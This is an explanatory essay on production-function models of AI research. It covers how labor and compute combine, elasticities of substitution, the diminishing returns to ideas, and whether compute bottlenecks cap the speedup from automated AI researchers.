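# Production-function models of AI research with labor and compute inputs

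## What goes into AI research and what comes out

A production function is an equation that gives the output of a process for any amounts of its inputs. A bakery's production function might have bakers and ovens as inputs and loaves as output, and an economist could use it to work out how many loaves a second oven would add with the same number of bakers. Economists and AI forecasters now write production functions for AI research. The inputs are cognitive labor and computing power ("compute"). The output is better algorithms, meaning methods that reach the same AI performance with less compute.

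Researchers use these models mostly to forecast how fast AI would progress if research labor grew much faster than compute. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can get more research labor by running more copies of them, and software improvements that reduce the compute each copy needs let it run even more. Compute is harder to expand quickly because chips have to be manufactured. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Labor might then grow a thousandfold while compute barely grows. No lab has ever been in that position, so predicting the result requires extrapolation, which a production function makes explicit. In *Will Compute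 Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out the usual objection to very fast progress, which is that a shortage of compute would hold up the extra labor.

### One project, from idea to result

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a researcher suspects that changing how a language model's layers connect would let it learn as much with less compute. She reads earlier work, decides the idea is worth testing and writes the code. Nearly all the input so far is labor. She then trains six small models, at three sizes, with and without the change, to see whether the gain holds up as models grow. The input to this step is nearly all compute. After the runs finish, the input is labor again, as she reads the results, decides whether the gain is real or an accident of the settings, and picks the next test.

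The two inputs depend on each other even in this small case. A more careful researcher might design a test that needs two runs instead of six, or see beforehand that the idea won't work and run none. Whitfill and Wu give this as the reason labor might substitute for compute, since choosing and designing experiments better can reduce the number needed. They also give a reason it may not, which is that somebody eventually has to test ideas in experiments that take a lot of compute. Both are plausible, and the project doesn't show how much compute labor can replace before the need for such experiments becomes the limit.

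If the change works, the company puts it into the recipe for its next large model. Training that model takes an enormous amount of compute, but by then the research is over and the company is using the result.

### Experiment, training and inference compute

A lab's compute has at least three uses. Experiment compute (K) tests research ideas, like the six small models above. Training compute goes into the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Inference compute runs existing models, mostly to serve customers, but also to run AI researchers. If an AI system replaces the researcher in the example, its reading and coding run on chips but still count as labor (L) in the production function, because they do the job her labor did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same three uses, but uses K for inference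 compute and E for experiment compute.

Running automated AI researchers may take only a small share of a company's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company using automated research will use 5–10% of its compute to run the AIs and 35% for their experiments.

Actual figures are scarce, and the best ones concern spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Since outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D)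 compute.

It then estimated the cost of the released models' final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. The estimated total for all the final runs was about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending.

The pattern also holds outside OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers and found that the final runs' share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest is not all K, because it also pays for synthetic training data and for models that are never released. The final run's share of computing operations is probably higher than its share of spending, since chips sit idle more often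 during research than during a final run.

Whitfill and Wu's data show how much the categories matter. Lacking figures for research compute, they multiplied estimates of the training compute in released models by one third, because a press report had put OpenAI's research and training spending in a ratio of 1 to 3. In Epoch AI's split, everything other than the final training runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Both would call the quantity research compute, but the two ratios differ 27-fold, mostly because of what "training" covers. Whitfill and Wu's estimates rest on changes over time, so an error of constant size would do them little harm, but a ratio that drifted over the years would do them a lot of harm.

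### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

Modelers combine labor and compute into a single quantity, research effort (R), and study how R responds to each input. The standard measure is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.7%, compute's elasticity is 0.7. If the elasticity stays at 0.7 as compute grows, doubling compute multiplies research effort by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

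An elasticity describes a small step. For a thousandfold rise in labor, what matters is how easily one input can replace the other. Set today's labor, compute and research effort all equal to 1, hold compute there, and compare three simple rules:

| Rule for research effort | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The smaller of L and K | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of L × K | 3.2 | 32 |
| Average of L and K | 5.5 | 500 |

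Under the first rule, the inputs are perfect complements. Every experiment needs a fixed amount of each, so extra researchers have nothing to run without more compute. Under the last rule, they are perfect substitutes, and labor alone can increase research effort without limit. The square root lies in between, so extra labor always helps, but by less and less.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) puts these cases on one scale. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to labor. A cost-minimizing lab will shift toward compute, and σ measures how far. With σ = 2, the ratio of compute to labor rises fourfold, so spending on compute doubles relative to spending on labor. With σ = 0.5, the ratio rises only 1.4-fold, and relative spending on compute falls by about 30%. With σ = 1, the ratio doubles, which offsets the lower price and leaves relative spending unchanged. Economists therefore call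 the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. In the table, σ is zero in the first row, 1 in the second and infinite in the third.

### The cost-share rule

Nobody can double a lab's compute, hold everything else fixed and measure the effect, but under certain conditions the elasticities can be inferred from the lab's budget. This follows from Whitfill and Wu's set-up, in which each lab picks the cheapest mix of labor and compute for the research effort it wants.

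Suppose a unit of labor costs w and a unit of compute costs p, so the lab spends wL + pK. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute and the last dollar spent on labor must add the same amount, m, to research effort, R. Otherwise the lab could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. Raising compute by 1% costs 1% of pK, so it adds 1% of m × pK to research effort. Dividing by R gives the percentage change, so compute's elasticity is m × pK / R. By the same steps, labor's is m × wL / R. The ratio of compute's elasticity to labor's therefore equals the ratio of compute spending to labor spending. If doubling both inputs also doubles research effort, as Whitfill and Wu assume, the elasticities add up to 1, and each one equals its input's share of spending.

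A lab that broke the rule would be wasting money. Suppose both elasticities are 0.5, but a lab spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on labor. Moving $1 million from compute to labor would cut compute by 1.4%, which lowers research effort by 0.7%, and increase labor by 3.3%, which raises research effort by 1.7%. The lab would get about 1% more research effort on the same budget, and could keep gaining by moving money until it spent equally on both.

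Epoch AI has collected spending at three companies for which some data exist:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

These compute shares need some correction. R&D compute includes final training runs, and removing those at the rates Denain and Wu found lowers both Chinese companies' shares to about 70%. The staff column covers the whole company, so counting only researchers would raise the shares again. Anthropic's row is based on press reports of its projections. If the rule holds, about 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for labor seems a fair first guess.

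Compute's share of a lab's budget probably matches its true elasticity only loosely. Labs don't know their own elasticities, and one that overrates compute will buy too much of it, which makes the elasticity look higher than it is. Labs also can't adjust their spending freely. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic's computing obligations run for years and include minimum payments however much capacity it uses, although either side can cancel its large contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. If a lab is stuck with more compute than it wants, its compute share will be above the true elasticity. If it can't get enough chips at the going price, the share will be below. The second case may have been more common in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in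 the price of chip time. Automation adds an accounting problem, because the cost of running AI researchers belongs with labor but will probably be counted as compute.

Even perfect budget data would show only the elasticity at today's mix of labor and compute. The square-root rule and the averaging rule in the earlier table both have elasticities of 0.5 at the starting point, and a cost-minimizing lab would split its budget equally under either. But with a thousand times the labor and the same compute, the averaging rule gives 16 times as much research output as the square-root rule.

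### How fast the inputs grow

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so its computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this computing power was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times the level two years earlier. Google DeepMind had perhaps 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though both estimates have wide error bars.

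Only part of this growth went to research. OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas the 2024 spending figures imply that nearly three quarters went to R&D that year. If capacity followed spending, compute for R&D roughly tripled in 2025 while the total quadrupled.

The world's stock of AI chips also about tripled in 2025. A lab's compute can grow faster than the world stock only if the lab takes a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects the leading labs to reach the limit of this within several years if they keep up their pace. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require more than doubling annual investment, which is already near $1 trillion.

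Staff numbers are harder to find, and they cover whole companies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). An anonymous *Private Company Research Note*, which is weak evidence, reports that the company grew from 2,300 to 3,000 people in the first quarter of that year. If that is right, headcount rose by about three quarters over the next six months. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as in the first half of 2025, according to the company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

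Compute is not actually fixed, as Forethought acknowledges. Modelers hold it fixed to isolate what software can do alone. How much this simplification matters depends on the timescale. If compute triples every year, it grows by about a third in three months, which hardly matters next to a thousandfold rise in labor, but it grows 27-fold in three years.

### What a modeler has to decide

Production-function models of AI research differ in which inputs they include and how they combine them. All of them include at least labor and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues add inference compute and data as separate inputs, and Whitfill and Wu try a version that replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. Most papers combine the inputs with a CES function, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same at every mix of labor and compute.

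The output is usually software efficiency (A), which measures how much less compute it takes to reach a given performance than it did with some reference set of algorithms. By one such measure in Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some progress is hard to convert into an amount of compute. Forethought's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by turning an existing model into a usable conversation partner.

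Outsiders have to estimate most of these quantities from incomplete information. The biggest unknowns listed by Cunningham and colleagues include how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the labs and how R&D budgets are split between people, data, experiments and inference. Companies could measure both, and Cunningham and colleagues think publishing them is feasible.

The last modeling choice is how much harder it becomes to find improvements once researchers have found the easy ones. Most of the models represent this with a single number, the difficulty exponent (β). If β is high enough, progress can slow down even as a lab keeps adding people and chips.

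## Why steady progress needs growing research effort

The difficulty exponent comes from the economics of growth. To explain why living standards rise at a fairly steady rate, economists built models in which researchers produce ideas and ideas make the economy more productive. AI forecasters adopted the central equation and replaced productivity with software efficiency.

Paul Romer published an influential version in 1990. With A for the stock of ideas and R for the number of researchers, it is:

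dA/dt = δ R A

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and δ is a constant that sets how productive researchers are. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g_A = δR. A fixed number of researchers therefore keeps A growing by the same percentage forever, and twice as many researchers double the growth rate. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), Romer considered whether a larger stock of ideas would make new ones harder to find, but saw no evidence of it in recent history.

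Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while economic growth rates had stayed flat, which Romer's equation can't explain. In a second paper that year, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones modified the equation to fit these trends. Romer later said he thought Jones was right that the model needs "some kind of diminishing returns", in a 2018 interview quoted in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021).

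Jones's version adds two exponents:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

### What the exponents mean

The parallelization exponent, λ, accounts for duplicated work. If two teams at a lab unknowingly test the same idea at the same time, the lab spends twice the effort for one result. With λ = 1, no effort is lost to duplication, and doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling it raises the speed only 1.4-fold.

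The other exponent, 1 − β, is the net result of two opposite effects of past progress. Earlier ideas help because researchers can start from methods that already work, but they also make further progress harder because the easy ideas have already been used. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of large gains in AI that can't be repeated: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

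With β = 0, the equation gives Romer's steady percentage growth. With β = 1, the two effects cancel, so a unit of effort always adds the same absolute amount to A, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. When β is between 0 and 1, the absolute gains grow, but more slowly than A. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

Dividing the equation by A shows what happens to percentage growth:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

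If β is above zero, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, unless research effort rises enough to make up for it.

### Growing effort and frozen effort

Suppose A grows at a constant rate. Then the right side of the last equation must stay constant too, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ g_R = β g_A, or:

g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

Steady progress therefore requires steadily growing effort, and the return to research, r, determines how fast effort must grow for a given rate of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance falls about threefold a year. If β = 0.5 and λ = 1, a lab has to increase its research effort 1.7-fold every year to maintain that pace, which amounts to an almost 16-fold increase over five years.

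Now suppose the lab freezes its effort instead. Since g_A is proportional to A^(−β), the growth rate falls at β times the rate at which A grows, so dg/dt = −β g². It follows that 1/g rises by β every year. Starting from an initial growth rate g0:

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β g0 t)

Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. With β = 0.5, the denominator after five years is 1 + 0.5 × 1.10 × 5 ≈ 3.75, so the growth rate has dropped to about 0.29, which means software efficiency is rising about 1.34-fold a year. The result depends heavily on β:

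| β | Yearly pace after five years of frozen effort | Total gain over the five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0× | 243× |
| 0.2 | 1.7× | 41× |
| 0.5 | 1.34× | 14× |
| 1 | 1.18× | 6.5× |
| 3 | 1.06× | 2.6× |

If research effort is frozen, progress never quite stops in this model, since A keeps rising as a power of time. It speeds up only if β is negative, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, for fields from farming to AI algorithms, don't support that. Effort doesn't stay frozen if AI does the research, because R then grows as the software improves.

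### Eighteen times the effort for the same Moore's law

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020; working paper 2017), which tests Romer's assumption directly. The paper defines research productivity in each field as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If Romer's equation holds, this ratio stays constant.

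Firms report research spending more often than headcounts, so the economists divided spending by the average income of college-educated men to get an "effective number of researchers". Money spent on equipment counts as the researchers it could have hired. This method also partly adjusts for talent, since a field that hires less able people should pay them less.

Moore's law is their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. The working paper gives these figures for other fields:

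| Field | Measure of progress | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23× | 52× |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6× | 12× |
| New US drugs, 1970–2014 | Number of approvals | 9× | 5× |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24× | 25× |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | 23× | 41× |

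Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. For heart disease, the input is the number of published clinical trials.

The decline isn't universal. In Bloom and colleagues' estimates that include work on crop protection, research productivity for cotton rose slightly. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped sharply. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial fell from more than eight to just over one. Ideas in a young field may get easier to find before they get harder, which matters for AI because many of its methods are only a few years old.

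Research productivity can fall sharply even when β is low. For Moore's law, productivity fell by about 7% a year while A grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. The working paper's estimate for the US economy is 3.4. Productivity fell fast in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research quickly, but each doubling of effort still went with about five doublings of transistor count.

However, some of the gap between 0.2 and 3.4 comes from the choice of units. If chip designers counted transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, the measured growth rate would halve and β would double, even though the research was the same. Estimates of β for chips or corn therefore don't simply carry over to software.

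### Disputes over ideas and researchers

Guzey and colleagues object that the conclusion depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold if one idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if one idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also found the definition inconsistent. Life expectancy and crop yields have both grown roughly in a straight line, but the medical cases use absolute gains in years of life while the crop cases use percentage gains.

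Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their subject is exponential growth. They had already conceded in the working paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This seems to answer the criticism of the production function, though perhaps not of the title. When β is between 0 and 1, the equation predicts the pattern in both semiconductor figures, with the absolute gain per researcher rising and the percentage gain falling. Forecasters of AI progress are interested in the percentage gain.

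The objections to the data are harder to dismiss. Guzey and colleagues note that total factor productivity in the US fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Total factor productivity is therefore a poor measure of what researchers discovered, and the estimate of 3.4 deserves little weight. The researcher count is also uncertain. Only 8% of Intel's patents were in semiconductors by 2010, so much of its research spending may have had nothing to do with Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of counting and found that industry-wide effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold. With λ = 1, those increases imply r of about 7 and 5, respectively. Guzey and colleagues can reduce the increase to zero only by adding guesses about declining talent and aging companies, and even they find it implausible that the true increase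 was zero.

Fort and colleagues asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They matched patents to US firms from 1977 onward and found that patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had risen. A 1% increase in a firm's research spending went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker hadn't weakened, but the growth that patents don't explain had declined.

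A patent count, though, measures absolute additions to the stock of ideas, and under the equation these additions can rise per unit of effort whenever β is below 1. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the finding is evidence against a β of 3, but it is consistent with a β of 0.5, at which steady progress would still need growing effort.

Their more damaging criticism is that Bloom and colleagues can match any series by choosing a β for it, so the match doesn't show that a larger A made research less productive. Regulation or changes in market structure could have slowed growth over the same decades. If the slowdown came with the passing of time rather than with the advance of A, a lab that made ten years of progress in one year wouldn't necessarily face ten years' worth of extra difficulty.

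### Why a steady history reveals only r

Even with perfect data, a long period of steady growth yields only one equation, g_A = (λ/β) g_R. The two growth rates determine the ratio r = λ/β, but not λ or β separately. Suppose one lab has λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and another has λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Both have r = 2, so if each increases research effort 1.7-fold a year, software efficiency roughly triples yearly at both, and an outsider could not tell from their records which lab has which parameters.

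The two labs would start to progress at different rates as soon as the growth of their effort changed. If both froze their effort, after five years the first lab's progress would have slowed to 1.34-fold a year and the second's to 1.59-fold. If both suddenly had 1,000 times as much research effort, the growth rate would immediately jump 1,000-fold at the first lab and 32-fold at the second. The size of this jump depends on λ, and how fast it fades depends on both λ and β.

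History offers few examples of research effort expanding suddenly. Fort and colleagues' patent elasticities describe one firm spending more, so they can't serve as estimates of λ, which also reflects the duplication that arises when every firm expands at once. Partly because economists don't agree on a value for λ, Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 in their main results. They suggest that λ may be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one, because a field that doubles within a year has less time to find good people and divide up the work. An r estimated from decades of gradual growth could then overstate the gain from a sudden, large increase in AI researchers.

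The ratio r is more useful than β for judging whether progress can sustain itself. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology has no natural units, so β has no meaning until someone picks a scale. Measuring progress in units of compute saved fixes the scale, and researchers can then estimate r directly from how much efficiency and effort have grown.

### Higher levels and faster growth

Economists call Jones's model "semi-endogenous". Growth is endogenous in that it comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something the model takes as given. In Jones's version this is mainly population growth, because a growing population keeps the number of researchers growing.

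If a government permanently doubles the share of people who work in research, growth speeds up at first. As A rises, further progress gets harder, and the growth rate drifts back to r g_R, which the policy doesn't change. In the long run, A is 2^r times as high as it would have been without the policy. Jones (2002) found that the share of US workers who were scientists and engineers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. An increase like that can raise growth for decades, but it can't go on forever, because the share can't exceed 100%.

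The same holds for a lab that gets a one-time, permanent thousandfold increase in research effort. If the ratio r = 1, software efficiency eventually settles at a thousand times the level it would otherwise have reached and then grows no faster than before, whatever the individual values of λ and β.

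## How far unlimited labor can speed research when compute is fixed

To multiply its research effort by a thousand, a lab would normally need a thousand times the labor and a thousand times the compute. Automating research provides only the labor. How much the lab gains from that alone depends on the formula that combines the two inputs, and most modelers use the CES function:

R = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

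L and K are effective research labor and experiment compute, measured as multiples of their present amounts, so L, K and R all equal 1 today. The compute weight, a, lies between 0 and 1 and equals the elasticity of R with respect to K at today's mix of inputs. The substitution parameter, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, is a rescaling of the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is negative when labor and compute are complements and positive when they are substitutes.

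### Special cases of the formula

If ρ = 1, the exponents drop out and R is the weighted average aK + (1 − a)L, the case of perfect substitutes.

When ρ is a large negative number, research effort depends almost entirely on the scarcer input. If ρ = −10 and a = 0.5, with compute at 1 and labor at 1,000, then labor's term is 1,000^(−10), which is practically zero, so R = 0.5^(−0.1), or about 1.07. Raising labor from 1 to 1,000 has increased research effort by 7%. As ρ goes to minus infinity, even that gain vanishes and R becomes the smaller of K and L, a case economists call fixed proportions.

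At exactly ρ = 0 the exponent 1/ρ has no value, but the formula still approaches a limit. For very small ρ, K^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln K, and L^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln L. The bracket is then about 1 + ρ(a ln K + (1 − a) ln L), and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives e^(a ln K + (1 − a) ln L). This is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = K^a L^(1−a)

With a = 0.5, it is the square root of L × K.

### Deriving the ceiling

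Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero. With ρ = −0.2, for example, it falls from 1 to 0.25 when labor grows a thousandfold and to 0.06 when labor grows a millionfold. In the limit only compute's term remains:

R → a^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, adding labor while compute is fixed cannot raise research effort above 0.5^(−5) = 32 times today's level. Doubling compute doubles that ceiling. Under Cobb-Douglas there is no ceiling, because R = L^(1−a) keeps rising as long as L does.

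| ρ | σ | Ceiling with a = 1/2 | Ceiling with a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

The ceiling also depends heavily on a, as the last column shows, though modelers argue mostly about ρ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats a as the less important parameter and sets it to 0.5 throughout. Raising a to 2/3 lowers the ceiling from 32-fold to 7.6-fold, and at 0.7, the rough figure from lab budgets, the ceiling is 6-fold.

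The parallelization exponent, λ, can lower the ceiling further. The figures above are multiples of research effort, and they equal multiples of the pace of progress only if λ = 1, as Forethought in effect assumes. If λ = 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort speeds progress only 5.7-fold.

The ceiling also depends on the starting date. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, a tenfold rise in labor makes research 2.8 times as fast. From that point, more labor could speed research by at most another factor of 11.5, and compute's elasticity would have risen from 0.5 to 0.61. Ceilings estimated before and after AI tools began to help researchers are therefore not directly comparable.

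### How much labor it takes to get near the ceiling

A lab would need an enormous amount of labor to get close to the ceiling of 32, so the ceiling is a poor forecast of how much research would speed up. With ρ = −0.2, reaching half the ceiling means the bracket in the formula must fall to 16^(−0.2), or 0.574. L^(−0.2) must then be 0.149, so L is about 14,000 times today's labor. Reaching half the ceiling takes about 280 billion times today's labor with ρ = −0.1, but only 17 times with ρ = −0.4.

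This table gives research effort for a = 0.5 and fixed compute:

| Labor | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| × 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| × 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

After a tenfold rise in labor, the forecasts for ρ = −0.2 and Cobb-Douglas differ by about an eighth, even though only the first has a ceiling. Forethought considers the differences within this range small until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since at a thousandfold Cobb-Douglas already gives three times as much research effort as ρ = −0.2.

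Once research effort reaches its ceiling, progress continues but slows as improvements get harder to find. If unlimited labor arrived tomorrow at a lab with a ceiling of 32, λ = 1, β = 0.5 and software efficiency that now triples every year, progress would start 32 times as fast as today. It would return to today's pace after 21 months, when A^0.5 reached 32 and efficiency had risen about 1,000-fold. With a ceiling of 5, it would return to today's pace after about 18 months and a 25-fold gain. If efficiency had instead kept tripling every year, it would have risen about sevenfold in 21 months and fivefold in 18 months.

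### An elasticity borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for a low ceiling by analogy with US manufacturing. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it uses an estimate for labor and capital in manufacturing, 0.7. That makes ρ about −0.43, which gives a ceiling of 5 when a = 0.5. Forethought rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets about 6.

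Epoch AI concludes that an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. It doesn't show the calculation, and Forethought wasn't sure where the figure came from. The claim may refer to the fading described above. With a ceiling of 5 and β = 1, the pace returns to today's after a fivefold gain, which fits the claim. With β = 0.5, this takes a 25-fold gain, which is too large. On this reading, the conclusion needs a fairly high β as well as a low ρ.

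Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute contributes to progress, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't show how well labor would replace compute. Epoch AI also allows that AI research could be an exception, with σ of 1 or higher, but considers this unlikely.

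The manufacturing figure comes from a 2014 working paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. The published version (2021) lowered it to between 0.5 and 0.7, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 5. Oberfield and Raval used US census data to compare plants in places with different wages and estimate how much more capital per worker a plant uses where labor costs more. Within a plant the elasticity is only about 0.3 to 0.5. The sector-wide figure is higher because higher wages also shift sales from plants that rely on workers to plants that rely on machines. This shift accounts for about a third of all substitution.

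An AI lab might similarly shift effort from research that needs a lot of compute to research that needs little. Nobody knows whether this reallocation would be larger or smaller than the one among factories.

Oberfield and Raval's study is careful, but it doesn't address how far unlimited labor can speed research. Their elasticity covers only small changes in relative prices, and they neither assume nor derive a production function for the sector. The ceiling appears only if one puts their elasticity into a CES function and assumes it stays constant however much labor there is. The other estimates they list also vary widely, and include 0.78 for manufacturing, 0.84 for the US economy and 1.25 from a comparison of countries.

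Small differences between estimates of σ greatly change the ceiling. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 5 at σ = 0.7, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI labs are above or below 1 depending on whether they count compute or near-frontier experiments.

### Working backward from an implausible ceiling

Forethought's main reply to Epoch AI infers ρ from a plausible ceiling, rather than the ceiling from ρ. The economic estimates of ρ that it had heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Forethought then imagines trillions of superintelligent researchers joining a lab today and considers how many times faster algorithms would improve. It finds any speedup below 10 implausible and any below 30 somewhat implausible. With a = 0.5, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to ρ = −0.3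 and a ceiling of 30 to about −0.2, so Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

The judgment is based on what researchers could do if labor were abundant. They could run experiments at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early, optimize every part of the software, and come up with much better ideas for new algorithms. Forethought points out that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and much less to gain from optimizing each step. Factory data also reflect the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

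Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers to estimate the value of talent. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If that is right, a ceiling of 5 on the speedup is too low, because human-level talent alone would exceed it. But the estimate rests on eight guesses, and the comparison starts from a staff of only median researchers. Real labs already employ their best people, so they have less to gain.

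Inferring ρ from a guess about the ceiling is legitimate, but the resulting ρ is just that guess in another form and can't serve as separate evidence for it. The inferred ρ also depends on a. If a is 2/3, a ceiling of at least 30 requires ρ to be above −0.12. Combining ρ = −0.2 from Forethought with a value of a from lab budgets gives a ceiling of 6 to 8, which Forethought finds implausible.

Forethought's other arguments concern the formula more than its parameters. For example, it argues that elasticities are higher over long periods and that extrapolating so far beyond the data is risky. Even so, it gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

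### Accepting a low ceiling

Forethought acknowledges that a skeptic can accept the low ceiling and defend it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, offers some support for doing so. The interviewers described a company where 30 AI copies replace each employee and each thinks 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. They asked each researcher to consider a past project first, and then how long several years' worth of progress would take.

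Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so extra labor wouldn't produce enormous speedups. Others saw room for large gains. One suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case better researchers could pick more of those. Estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 2x to 20x.

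With a = 0.5 and 900 times the labor, a speedup of 2 corresponds to ρ = −1 and a speedup of 20 to about −0.07, so the answers cover most of the disputed range. They don't quite describe fixed compute, because the scenario let compute keep growing at its recent rate. Even so, a researcher who expects 900 times the labor to only double the pace has accepted a very low ceiling on the speedup, apparently after thinking about real projects.

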